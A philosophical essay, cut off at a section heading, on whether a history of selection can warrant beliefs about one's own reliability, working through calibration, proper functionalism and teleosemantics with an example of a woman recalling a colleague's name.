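# Can a history of selection warrant beliefs about one's own reliability?

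## Beliefs about one's own reliability and what could warrant them

A metacognitive belief is a belief about how well one's own memory, perception or reasoning works, in general or on one occasion. People form such beliefs constantly and rarely notice. A woman sees a former colleague across the street, recalls that his name is Martin, feels sure of it, and calls out to him. She relies on both her memory and her feeling that it is right this time. If she had felt unsure, she would probably have waved without calling out.

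Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes it reasonable to rely on such a feeling. Some argue that the process behind the feeling exists because it gave accurate results before, and that this history gives its present results some warrant. Such accounts are teleological, meaning they explain a thing by what it is for, and selectionist, because they take what a thing is for to depend on why a selection process kept it. Natural selection is the obvious candidate for such a process. Learning may be another, and the same question arises for the training of AI systems.

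Several things in the street scene are easy to confuse. The woman has a belief about the man, that his name is Martin. She also feels sure of that one recollection. And she has a general belief that her memory for names is good, which she held before she saw him and would probably keep after an embarrassing mistake. The monitor is the process that assesses her memory and produces the feeling of sureness or doubt.

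Psychologists measure momentary feelings of confidence separately from general beliefs about one's abilities. Rouault and Fleming (2020), in *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, call the first "local" and the second "global". People may well build the global estimates out of the local feelings. The review *The future of metacognition research* describes a continuum along which self-beliefs grow more stable as people combine their confidence over longer periods, though nobody yet has a precise model of how the levels connect. Self-beliefs can also vary with the breadth of the question. In *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, people high in anxiety and depression gave lower answers to questions like "how good do you think your memory is?", but their estimates of how they would do, or had done, on particular tasks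 showed no significant link with anxiety and depression. So whatever warrants trusting a feeling of confidence on one occasion need not warrant a general belief about one's reliability, or vice versa.

The woman feels sure of the name after she recalls it, whereas a feeling of knowing comes earlier, when she cannot yet recall the name but senses that she could. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, an overview of clinical studies, treats the two as different judgements that draw on different cognitive resources.

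### A hundred recollections

Suppose the woman recalls 100 names in the ordinary run of her life, and someone checks them all. Eighty are true. Her monitor marks each recollection "sure" or "unsure", with these results:

| | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| "Unsure" | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| All recollections | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

Reliability is the share of true beliefs among those a process produces in stated conditions. Suppose a woman's memory for names is 80% reliable in everyday conditions. It would presumably do worse with names she heard once at a loud party. Suppose also that whenever she feels sure of a name, she forms a second belief, "I have this one right", and that this second belief is true 90% of the time.

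The monitor is useful, within limits. If she acted on every recollection, she would use the wrong name 20 times. If she acts only when she feels sure, she uses the wrong name 8 times, but she also stays silent 8 times when she had the right name. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad a wrong name is compared with an awkward silence.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Of the claims a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true. "Sure" and "unsure" aren't numbers, so her calibration can be assessed only once she assigns numbers to them. If she means 90% by "sure" and 40% by "unsure", she is perfectly calibrated. If she means 99% and 95%, she is badly overconfident, because her average confidence is about 98% and her success rate is 80%.

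Even if she were overconfident, though, she would still give the higher number to the same recollections. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call it metacognitive sensitivity, and they start from a two-by-two count like the one above. They take the share of correct answers that got high confidence (here 72 of 80, or 90%) and the share of incorrect answers that did (8 of 20, or 40%). With no discrimination, these two rates would be equal. They match the percentages in the table's last column only because the woman feels sure exactly as often as she is right, 80 times each. In general, how often she is right when sure differs from how often she is sure when right.

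Discrimination can be summarized as the probability that a randomly chosen true recollection carries more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. The true one is rated "sure" and the false one "unsure" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The two tie with probability 0.42, so the total is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the area under what psychologists call a type 2 ROC curve. Fleming and Lau prefer it to simple correlations because, in theory, a general tendency to say "sure" does not affect it.

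Either calibration or discrimination can be perfect while the other is poor. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe someone who correctly thinks she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right but has no idea which ones. They also describe someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 60% on every incorrect one. That person separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but 60% is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

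Both measures depend on how well a person does the task as well as on how well she monitors her performance. Fleming and Lau point out that if she answers at chance, her correct answers are lucky guesses, and no monitoring could distinguish them from her errors. A poor discrimination score may therefore reflect a poor memory, so they also define metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination relative to how well the person does the task.

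### Reasons, facts and defeaters

Warrant is the standing that makes a belief a good route to truth. In the philosopher Tyler Burge's account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* sets out, a warranted believer must be well placed to reach the truth given her limitations and information, but she can still be wrong. The woman's belief about the name could have warrant even if it were one of the 8 false ones in the "sure" row. Graham uses the word in the same modest way in *Warrant, functions, history*. He prefers it to "justification", which suggests an ability to justify that small children and animals lack. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" for something stronger, whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

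Must the woman be able to give a reason for trusting her feeling? Internalists hold that a belief's warrant depends wholly on what is internal to the believer, which in the version most relevant here means reasons she could find by reflection and cite. Externalists hold that it may depend partly on facts she need not know, such as how often she is right when she feels sure, which in her case is 90% of the time.

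The best-known case against externalism comes from Laurence BonJour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* discusses it at length. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is still unjustified. Feelings of sureness look uncomfortably similar, because people trust them though hardly anyone has kept count of how often they were right.

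Externalists have their own case, from Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but she can't say why. The host is racist, and she picked up on subtle cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. Norman and Nour both have a reliable process and no reason they could cite, so intuitions about cases seem unlikely to settle the matter. Many externalists also accept some internal requirement alongside reliability, so they can agree with BonJour about Norman.

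A more general argument comes from children and animals. A small child can see that there is an apple on the table, and her belief seems warranted even though she could not defend it. Burge therefore divides warrant into justification, which rests on reasons open to reflection, and entitlement, which does not require such reasons. Fred Dretske also believes in entitlements but grounds them in the fact that some beliefs are irresistible. "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject," he writes. This would cover many feelings of sureness, but critics answer that being unable to help a belief may make a person blameless without giving her a good way of reaching the truth.

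The two camps also disagree about whether a belief's history can affect its standing. Suppose Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. Her source could have been reputable or plainly disreputable, and her present state of mind could be the same either way. Alvin Goldman and others think she now holds the belief responsibly only if her source was reputable, which would mean that a difference in history alone can change a belief's standing. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who are internalists, reply that the conscious quality of her recollection might justify the belief in both cases. Selectionists appeal to the history of a whole faculty rather than a single belief, but their argument also requires that the past can matter when nothing in the believer's present view reveals it.

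The internalists' other main argument concerns a deceived twin, who has exactly the woman's experiences and habits of thought, but whose surroundings a demon has arranged so that nearly all her beliefs are false. The twin's faculties are unreliable in those surroundings, yet she seems just as justified as the woman. A theory that measures reliability only by success in the believer's actual surroundings cannot explain why.

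Both sides can agree that warrant is open to loss. A defeater is a reason that removes the warrant a belief would otherwise have. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone sees a widget that looks blue, believes that it is blue, and then comes to believe that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may be blue all the same, but its look no longer supports the belief. (Some philosophers count the light itself as the defeater, even if nobody knows about it, and hold that it prevents knowledge. Loss of warrant in the present sense requires something in the believer's own view.)

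A defeater can count against a recollection or against relying on the feeling that comes with it. If the man's sister calls him Marcus, the woman has evidence that his name isn't Martin. If her doctor tells her that her new medicine makes wrong names feel right, she loses her reason to rely on the feeling, though she has learned nothing about the man. The monitor also produces defeaters. Her memory is right 80% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when she feels unsure, so her doubt is a good reason to withhold belief. Michael Williams argues, in a related objection to Dretske, that if a challenge can cancel someone's right to a belief, she must be able to answer challenges to keep it, and by that standard most young children would lose many of their entitlements.

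### Selection and function

Selection requires that items vary and that some are retained rather than others because of their effects. Graham illustrates natural selection with a population of beetles, half green and half brown, living on a leafy green plant. Birds with colour vision eat mostly the brown ones. Offspring inherit their parents' colour, so over the generations the population becomes almost entirely green, and the beetles are green because that colour hid their ancestors. Learning by trial and error works similarly within one lifetime. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) gives the example of an animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever. Only pulling the lever brings food, so the animal comes to do it more often.

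Theorists disagree about whether the items have to reproduce or be copied. Garson thinks they do not. Connections between neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, which he considers enough. A problem for this view is that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, yet nobody supposes that their hardness is *for* resisting erosion. In later work Garson agrees about the rocks and tries to exclude them by requiring retention within a population. He also concedes that his earlier statements of the theory created problems of their own.

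A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why selection kept or copied the trait. Hearts regularly pump blood and make a rhythmic noise, but people have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. Graham argues that there is no basis for this distinction without history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a rival, systemic theory on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the activity of the larger system, regardless of its past. Defenders of selected effects object that this theory gives a poor account of malfunction. On their own theory, a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, so a diseased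 heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. By the same reasoning, a monitor could have accuracy as its function and still be very inaccurate.

A trait functions normally when it works as it did when selection favoured it, and its normal conditions are the kind of circumstances in which that happened. Graham describes a surgeon who removes a patient's heart, puts it in a sterile dish and stimulates it with wires. The heart beats as it should, but no blood passes through it. It is functioning normally, but it does not fulfil its function because it is outside its normal conditions. "Normal" here refers to the history of selection rather than to what is usual, so the chest would still be the normal place for a heart even if every heart lay in a dish.

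Suppose selection kept the woman's monitor because her ancestors benefited from feeling sure mostly when they were right. Its function would then be to sort true recollections from false ones. It would function normally when it sorted by the same cues as it did in her ancestors, and its normal conditions would be those in which these cues were correlated with the truth. We cannot tell from the table of 100 recollections whether any of this is true, since a monitor that selection had kept because confident people win arguments might produce the same counts.

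If selection kept a monitor because it was accurate, does that history warrant the monitor's outputs? Graham and Plantinga both tie warrant to the proper working of faculties whose function is to produce true beliefs, though they disagree about where that function comes from. For someone who has never heard of natural selection, the history can provide warrant only if externalists are right that warrant may rest on facts she does not know. A biologist who had worked out the history could cite it as a reason, but she would have relied on her own memory and reasoning to work it out.

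## Warrant as the proper working of a faculty selected for truth

Proper functionalism is the view that a belief is warranted only if it comes from a properly working process whose function is to form true beliefs. Its closest rival is simple reliabilism, on which the process only has to be reliable. The two views mostly agree about everyday cases, because people's eyes and memories usually work properly and are usually right. The argument for adding proper working therefore depends on unusual cases, in which someone reaches the truth because a faculty is damaged.

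### Getting it right through damage

In *Proper Functionalism*, Kenneth Boyce and Alvin Plantinga borrow one such case from Roderick Chisholm, who credits it to Alexius Meinong. In their version, an ageing forest ranger has wind chimes outside his kitchen window. His hearing has failed without his noticing, so he can no longer hear the chimes, but he occasionally hallucinates their sound. Sometimes this happens while the wind is blowing, and he correctly believes that it is. Nothing seems wrong from his point of view, but he hardly knows that the wind is blowing.

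A reliabilist can explain this, since the ranger's hallucinations have no reliable connection with the wind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* counters this reply with a case of Plantinga's in which the process is perfectly reliable. Sam has a brain lesion that gives him many false beliefs but also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. That belief is true every time the lesion produces it, though Sam has no evidence for it. Plantinga thinks it obvious that Sam doesn't know he has a lesion, and his explanation is that the belief comes from a malfunction.

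The example also applies to beliefs about one's own memory. Suppose an injury damages a man's memory for names and also happens to convince him that his memory for names is bad. Everyone with this injury has the same conviction, and they are all correct. But the conviction is only another symptom of the injury, since nothing in the man's mind has checked his memory. If Plantinga is right about Sam, this metacognitive belief has no warrant even though it is true in every case.

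Richard Feldman doubted that proper working adds anything to reliability. Plantinga (1993) replies in *Why We Need Proper Function* with cases where a reliable faculty fails on one occasion. His vision is reliable, but after too much vodka it shows him pink rats on the bed, and his belief in the rats has little or no warrant. A friend of his named the wrong blood pressure medication to a medic just after a bear had hit him hard. The friend's memory was also reliable, but it wasn't working properly at that moment.

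Plantinga anticipates that a reliabilist might look only at how reliable the faculty is on the occasion in question, but he finds this harder to do than it looks. The test can't be whether the belief is true on that occasion, because a faculty in good order can still produce the odd false belief. If the test is instead whether the faculty would have given true beliefs in similar situations, then Sam's lesion passes it.

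Feldman's case on the other side is a pair of twins described by Oliver Sacks. They had serious cognitive impairments but could apparently see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen on the floor. Feldman thinks they know how many matches there are, though nothing designed them to know it. Plantinga replies that their faculties may malfunction in other ways without malfunctioning in this one, just as Mozart's extraordinary ear for music was no defect. If a fever later left one of the twins guessing wrongly, we would say that his gift had stopped working properly, which suggests that it had worked properly before. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it is easier to make for someone who thinks God may have given the twins an unusual design. A selectionist needs a history in which the gift was useful and persisted for that reason, and a rare by-product of abnormal development may have no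 such history.

Plantinga also discusses the feeling that a memory is right. He says that when people remember meeting Paul in California, the imagery may be so faint that it would suit Arizona equally well, but "California" feels right and "Arizona" feels wrong. The woman's sureness that the man across the street is called Martin seems closely related to this feeling. Plantinga suspects that some such feeling comes with every belief. If so, it can't distinguish warranted beliefs from the rest. His father once met a psychiatric patient who believed he had invented the method of human reproduction that populated Chicago, and that belief presumably felt right to the patient too.

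This would be too hasty a verdict on the woman's sureness, which varies from one recollection to the next. In the table of 100 recollections, she is right much more often when she feels sure, so her feeling carries information about whether she is right. But the patient's conviction could feel exactly the same. A proper functionalist can distinguish the two cases without appealing to the feeling, because her faculties are working as they should and his are not.

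### Plantinga's four conditions

Since Plantinga is after the warrant needed for knowledge, his conditions are demanding. To a first approximation, a belief has warrant if and only if:

1. the faculties that produce it are working properly;
2. they are working in the kind of environment that their design suits;
3. the part of the design plan that governs the belief is aimed at truth;
4. a belief formed in this way, in that kind of environment, has a high objective probability of being true.

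A design plan specifies how a thing is supposed to work. Plantinga models it as a set of triples of circumstance, response and purpose. One entry for the woman's monitor might be that when a name comes to mind quickly and with no competing names (the circumstance), she feels sure (the response), so that she can tell her true recollections from her false ones (the purpose).

Boyce and Plantinga explain why warrant requires other conditions besides proper working. Some parts of the mind may be there to help people survive, to relieve suffering or to make loyalty possible, and they can work perfectly while producing false beliefs. For example, the mind of someone who overrates her own memory might be working properly, if a flattering self-image is what keeps people going. Plantinga therefore requires a design aimed at truth. The design must also be good at producing true beliefs, because a designer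 can aim at truth and fail. Boyce and Plantinga imagine a well-meaning but incompetent angel who sets out to create thinkers and ends up with beings whose beliefs are mostly absurd, and who hit on a truth only by accident. The condition on the environment is needed because even well-designed thinkers could find themselves in surroundings where their methods fail badly.

On Plantinga's analysis, the more firmly someone holds a belief that meets these conditions, the more warrant it has. As it stands, the analysis does not explicitly require that her confidence match how often she is right. Someone who feels 99% sure when she should feel 90% sure would seem to gain warrant from her overconfidence, unless overconfidence is itself a malfunction. Plantinga offers the analysis as a first approximation, so this point may need refining, but it matters for beliefs about one's own reliability.

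Plantinga later accepted that the four conditions don't guarantee knowledge. In his counterexample, he parks his Chevrolet van in the football coach's space, and the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. He has also won another Chevrolet van in a contest but hasn't heard the news. He believes he owns a Chevrolet van, which is true, but only by luck. His faculties are working properly, and Indiana is an environment that suits them. Plantinga therefore distinguishes the broad environment of life on Earth from the specific circumstances in which a particular belief arises, and he requires those circumstances to be "favorable" too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since found several of his explanations of "favorable" unsatisfactory.

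### Selection in place of a designer

Plantinga first presents the account as neutral on whether God or evolution is the source of the design, but later argues that no naturalistic theory of functions succeeds. Graham considers those arguments ineffective. Ruth Millikan's theory is the natural replacement for a designer for selectionists. Her "proper functions" are selected-effect functions, which she finds in learned behaviour, words and tools as well as in organs and instincts.

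Millikan (1984) used this theory to analyse knowledge in *Naturalist Reflections on Knowledge*. In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, Graham (2023) takes her to require at least that the process that formed a belief has forming true beliefs as a function, that it is in normal conditions, and that the belief is true through its normal functioning. Graham thinks Millikan probably regards this as nearly sufficient for knowledge. So the woman would know that she has the name right if her monitor responded to the same cues as her ancestors' monitors did, in circumstances where those cues go with the truth, and if that is why she is right.

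In 2004 Michael Bergmann proposed an account of justification, which falls short of knowledge. He held that a belief is justified if it meets Plantinga's conditions other than the one about the environment. The faculties must work properly, have true belief as their function, and be reliable in the environment they suit, but the believer need not be in that environment now. On his account, the deceived twin or a brain in a vat can still have justified beliefs.

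Bergmann's change also reconciles two ideas about justification that seem to conflict. The first is that justified beliefs should have some connection with truth, and which methods lead to truth depends on the surroundings. People assume that an object still exists when it is hidden from view, which works well on Earth, but we can easily imagine a world where it wouldn't. The second is that the twin seems no less justified than the woman. On Bergmann's view, the method must suit a particular environment, but a person who uses it elsewhere can still be justified. His later statement of the view adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated, as the woman would if she accepted her doctor's warning about the medicine.

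Graham's view in his papers from 2010 to 2014 is close to Bergmann's, with selection as the source of functions. He holds that a belief is warranted when it comes from the normal functioning of a process whose function is to form true beliefs *reliably*. Sperm cells have the function of fertilizing eggs even though almost none of them do, because very rare success was enough for selection to keep them. Less reliable hearts lost out to more reliable ones, so Graham says that the function of hearts is to pump blood reliably. A monitor might resemble either sperm or hearts. If our ancestors kept a sense of doubt because it very rarely prevented a disastrous mistake, its function would be to catch mistakes, but not to catch them reliably, and that history would give no warrant to an individual feeling of doubt.

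Graham also thinks the believer must have acquired the process in a way that gives it a function for her. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a device in his brain that makes him form accurate beliefs about the temperature. Its designer gave it a purpose, but in Graham's view the man's beliefs have no warrant, because the device has no function for *him*. An implant that made the woman feel sure of exactly the right names would presumably not give her warrant either, at least at first.

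Graham holds that a belief can have warrant because the faculty that formed it works as it did in the creature's ancestors. To explain why, he distinguishes two kinds of norms. Some norms guide people, who must be able to think about them in order to follow them. Others are standards that come with a function. A heart meets such a standard when it beats as it should, though it can't think about the standard. Graham thinks warrant has to involve the second kind, because a chimpanzee can have a warranted belief about what it sees without any concept of evidence or accuracy. A process whose function is to reliably form true beliefs can meet three standards: forming a true belief, working normally, and forming a true belief because it worked normally. Graham picks working normally, because a creature can leave normal conditions without any sign that it has done so, and he thinks its beliefs keep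 their warrant when it does.

### Five grades of warrant for one feeling of sureness

In his 2023 paper, Graham distinguishes five grades of warrant and no longer treats these accounts as competing descriptions of one thing. Each grade is normative in the sense that it involves a process working as it should. He leaves open which of them knowledge requires. In the table below, the belief is the woman's verdict that she has Martin's name right, and the process is her monitor. The entries rest on the assumption that the monitor does have the function of reliably producing true verdicts.

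| Grade | What it requires | What that means for the verdict on Martin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The monitor functions normally, and it is reliable when it does so in normal conditions | She may be anywhere, and the verdict may be false |
| Two | Grade one, and the monitor is in normal conditions now | She meets him in ordinary circumstances, but the verdict may still be false |
| Three | Grade two, and the verdict is true because the monitor functioned normally in those conditions | She has the name right, and not by a fluke |
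| Four | Grade three, and the monitor would not easily have led her to a false verdict in her circumstances | Nothing nearby could easily have fooled her |
| Five | Grade three, and the verdict is true in every possible world in which the monitor produces it | Error is impossible |

Variations on the street scene show how the grades differ. If a film crew has filled the street with actors who look exactly like the woman's old colleagues, and she calls out to a stranger, feeling as sure as ever, her verdict has only grade one because she is outside normal conditions. On an ordinary day it would have grade two. Of her 80 "sure" verdicts in everyday life, 8 are false, but those 8 can have grade two just as the other 72 can.

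A true verdict can still fall short of grade three. She may have mistaken the man for another former colleague who is also called Martin, and so got the name right by luck. At most 72 of her "sure" verdicts therefore reach grade three, and we can't tell from the table of recollections how many of those 72 were right by luck. Her verdict fails grade four if Martin has an identical twin, Oscar, who walks down the same street every morning. Her monitor worked well when she met Martin today, but she could easily have met Oscar and felt just as sure. A monitor that sometimes errs about ordinary names can't reach grade five.

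Bergmann's justification is grade one. Plantinga's four conditions come close to grade two, and his later addition raises his account to about grade four, if "favorable" circumstances are those in which the believer would not easily go wrong. Millikan's account of knowledge is near grade three, as is Ernest Sosa's "apt" belief, which is accurate because the believer exercised a competence. Warrant in the modest sense, which does not guarantee truth, covers grades one and two. Someone who asks "can I trust this feeling?" probably wants at least grade two, because grade one leaves open whether the feeling is any use in her circumstances.

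### From function to reliability

All five grades require that the process be reliable in normal conditions. Plantinga had to add this requirement separately, because a designer can give something a purpose that it never achieves. Graham mentions the many failed inventions that never once fulfilled their function. He argues that functions from selection are different, because having one requires past success. His argument goes roughly as follows.

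1. A process has a certain effect as its selected-effect function only if earlier instances of the process had that effect and selection kept the process because they did.
2. If the process had to produce the effect reliably in order to be kept, its function is to produce the effect reliably.
3. Normal functioning and normal conditions are, by definition, how and where the process worked when selection favoured it.
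4. So if a process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, earlier instances of it did reliably form true beliefs by functioning normally in normal conditions.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, the process reliably forms true beliefs whenever it functions normally in normal conditions.

Graham thinks the link from function to reliability is necessary and that we can know it without investigation. If the earlier instances had not been reliable, the process would have a different function or none. He adds that the argument works for any theory on which functions depend on past effects, including the one he now prefers, which doesn't involve selection.

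Whether any particular process has this function, however, is contingent. Every widow once had a spouse, but knowing this doesn't help us find out whether a particular neighbour is a widow. Likewise, if the woman's monitor has the function of reliably marking true recollections, then it is reliable in normal conditions. But whether it has that function depends on what happened to her ancestors, and she can't settle that from her feeling of sureness or from the theory of functions. Anyone who infers that a monitor must be reliable "because that's what it's for" has assumed that it has this function, which is what needs evidence.

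The conclusion also does not specify how reliable the faculty is. Selection keeps what is reliable enough, and how much is enough depends on the alternatives and the consequences of error. The woman could not use the argument to determine whether her "sure" verdicts are right 90% of the time or 70%.

The move to step 5 relies on the idea that a process that works in the same way in the same kind of circumstances will have the same success. This is reasonable, but the woman benefits only if "the same kind" covers modern streets as well as ancestral environments, and the definition of normal conditions extends only to circumstances relevantly similar to the original ones.

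Graham draws a further conclusion to explain why warrant survives outside normal conditions. Reliabilists often say that a deceived person's belief has warrant because the same process *would* be reliable in normal conditions. A stricter reliabilist can reply that the belief *would* then have warrant in those conditions, but has none here. Graham answers that we can't fully understand what it is for such a process to work normally except in terms of its getting things right. Normal functioning therefore doesn't just happen to accompany true beliefs in some places, and a process that works normally meets a standard connected with truth wherever it is. This gives grade one a closer tie to truth than the simple "would" does, but it is harder to say whether the tie is close enough. A heart beating in a surgeon's dish also meets a standard connected with pumping blood, even though it isn't pumping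 any.

### A warranted memory and a belief about memory

Suppose, as the selectionist claims, that selection kept human memory because it was reliably accurate. If the woman's memory is functioning normally in normal conditions and she recalls that the man's name is Martin, her belief about his name has warrant. This does not yet show whether her belief that her memory is accurate has warrant.

Proper functionalists assess a belief by the process that produced it. Suppose a woman remembers a man's name. Her memory produced her belief about the name, and the process that monitors her memory produced her belief that she has it right. Her general belief that she is good with names has another source, perhaps years of feeling that she had names right or what her mother used to say about her. Each of these processes needs its own function for the beliefs it produces to have warrant. Graham treats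 testimony in the same way. He argues that the capacity to understand and filter what people say has its own function of reliably forming and sustaining true beliefs, rather than attributing the warrant of those beliefs to the function of hearing or memory.

A person's memories can be warranted when his belief about their reliability is not, and the reverse is also possible. A man with a good memory may believe that it is good out of vanity. If vanity was selected because it made people attractive or persistent, his belief gets no warrant from that history, even though it is true and his memories are warranted. Another man's memory may be failing while the faculty that monitors it works properly. His memories have lost much of their warrant, but his belief that they are unreliable is well warranted.

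Memory and monitor might be one mechanism, with the same event in the brain both bringing the name to mind and making it feel right. But a single mechanism can have several effects, and selection may have favoured only some of them. A doctor can learn a good deal about how well a heart is pumping from the sound of its beat, though making that sound is not the heart's function. A feeling of sureness could likewise be a by-product of good recall that selection never favoured for itself. It would still separate true recollections from false ones as well as it does in the table. However, the selectionist could not credit it with warrant on the basis of memory's history, and would need another source, such as what the woman has learned about when to rely on the feeling.

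One might try to close the gap by making trust in one's memory a condition of having warranted memories at all. Sosa proposed something similar: direct knowledge requires some awareness of the belief's source and of how good that source is, both in general and in the case at hand. Plantinga allows that mature and self-conscious knowledge may need such awareness, but answers that a ten-year-old boy can know his own name without it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers would say the same of animals that remember things. If they are right, warranted memories don't depend on any belief about memory.

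Still, confidence in one's faculties matters to using them. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, calls something an authenticity-condition of an inquiry if doubting it would rationally require doubting the method or the significance of its result, whatever that result is. For example, finding out about the weather by looking has the authenticity-condition that one's eyes are working properly. Similarly, if the woman seriously doubts her memory for names, she can't reasonably go on relying on "Martin". A proper functionalist can deny that she therefore first needs a warranted belief that her memory works. Doubt takes warrant away, as a defeater does, and Bergmann's condition about defeaters allows for that. But a belief can be free of doubts without resting on a further belief that there is nothing to doubt, as when the boy knows his name without ever having considered whether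 there is anything to doubt.

This also prevents a regress. If the woman wonders whether her monitor is reliable, her answer will come from some further process, which may or may not have the right function, and she could then ask about that process too. Her original verdict has warrant if the monitor has the right function and is working normally, even if she never answers these questions. But she can't count the warrant of her memories, or even of her individual verdicts, as warrant for the general claim that she is reliable.

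### Biological benefits and epistemic standards

Mona Simion objects that Graham appeals to the wrong kind of history. Natural selection keeps a process because it helps creatures survive and reproduce. That benefit is biological, so a function that comes from it would seem to set a biological standard. When a heart works as it was selected to work, we call it healthy. Graham would then need to explain why a memory or a monitor that meets the same sort of standard is *epistemically* in order, and not just healthy.

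Graham has part of an answer. He counts a standard as epistemic if we understand it in terms of promoting true belief and avoiding error, and a process with the function of reliably forming true beliefs meets standards of that kind. He admits that this doesn't by itself prove that warrant consists in meeting them, since there may be other kinds of epistemic norm. He also relies on the claims that animals and small children can meet such standards and that people can keep meeting them outside normal conditions. His 2014 definition of a function requires that the effect benefit the creature, but he leaves the notion of benefit unexplained, and Simion's objection targets this point.

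She repairs the account by holding that only epistemic functions ground warrant. A process has an epistemic function if it persists because it produced an epistemic benefit. She also takes the relevant product to be knowledge, whereas Graham takes it to be true belief. This difference matters in the case of the two colleagues called Martin. The woman's lucky verdict is true, so on Graham's account the monitor has fulfilled its function, though not in the way that grade three requires. If the monitor's function is to produce knowledge, it has failed, because a verdict that is true by luck is not knowledge.

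The repair ties warrant more closely to function but makes the required history harder to find. An epistemic benefit has to help explain why the process persists, and this is easier to imagine in learning than in natural selection, which doesn't favor true belief for its own sake. For example, someone who stops trusting the names that come to her at loud parties, after finding that they are usually wrong, is keeping or dropping habits according to their accuracy. For an inherited monitor, the selectionist would have to show that truth was more than a means to survival, or else defend Graham's view that a standard of truth is epistemic however it came about. Simion's objection doesn't affect Graham's argument for reliability in normal conditions, which needs only a history of reliable success. They disagree about why reliability with that history should count as warrant.

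## How selection fixes what a state of confidence means

Any dispute about whether the woman's feeling of sureness is warranted assumes that the feeling, unlike a heartbeat, can be true or false. If she feels sure of "Martin" and the man's name is Marcus, her feeling is mistaken only if it means something, such as that she has the name right.

Teleosemantics is the view that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most of its defenders understand functions as selected effects, so for them the history that Graham appeals to would also determine what the feeling means. One might also infer that if selection gave the feeling the meaning "this is right", then it was presumably right most of the time, and perhaps still is.

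A simpler theory, which ignores history and says that a state means whatever causes it, cannot account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state means whatever causes states of that kind, it means "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Similarly, of the 80 names the woman felt sure of, 8 were false, perhaps because they were merely familiar. On the causal theory, her feeling would mean "this name is right or merely familiar", and it would be true all 80 times. Functions leave room for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function.

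### What the users of a signal need

Millikan's version starts from a producer, which makes a signal, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other. In her standard example, a beaver senses danger and splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. To find out what the splash means, we look at the past occasions on which diving helped beavers survive and so helped preserve the habit, and ask what had to be true for diving to help in the way it did. There had to be danger nearby at the time, because a beaver that dives when there is no danger only wastes energy. The splash therefore means "danger here, now".

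The match between splash and danger only has to hold often enough for the consumers to benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to States of Affairs* describes a similar standard for language, on which sentences can have the function of matching the facts if enough past sentences were true and their truth explains why people kept using them.

In the woman's case, the producer is her monitor, and the consumers are whatever processes determine whether she calls out, searches her memory further or asks someone. Suppose selection kept these processes because acting on a sure recollection led her ancestors to the right plant or ally. What had to be true for those actions to succeed?

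Her ancestors needed memories that were reliable in general, but they also needed oxygen, and nobody wants the splash to mean "there is oxygen". A common reply on Millikan's behalf is that a signal's meaning includes only conditions specific to it, which don't normally hold when the signal is absent. General reliability fails this test. The woman's memory for names is 80% reliable whether or not she feels sure of a particular name, so a feeling that comes and goes from one name to the next is a poor candidate for a signal of it. (Her memory may work better on some days than on others, and a feeling that followed those changes could mean "my memory is working well today".)

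The monitor presumably responds to ease of recall, which varies from name to name. But ease of recall did not benefit an ancestor who recalled the wrong plant. On Millikan's theory, then, "sure" means that the recollection is right, and the 8 false verdicts are errors.

Confidence also comes in degrees, which makes honeybees a better model than beavers. The length and direction of a bee's waggle dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly, so a single rule gives each dance its own meaning. If people act more readily the more confident they are, a similar rule might pair each degree of confidence with a chance of being right. Part of the function of confidence would then be to match that chance, so a woman who feels 99% sure of names she gets right 90% of the time would misrepresent her chances, even when she has the name right.

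This changes if selection kept the feeling for another reason. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures who enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection kept the response to red only for that reason. Millikan accepts that their state represents the absence of snorf, not red, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a group of them if they had a red flag. Pietroski thinks this result is a reason to reject her theory. By Millikan's reasoning, if selection kept human sureness only because confident people win arguments, it wouldn't mean "this is right", whatever it feels like.

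### Rightness or ease of recall?

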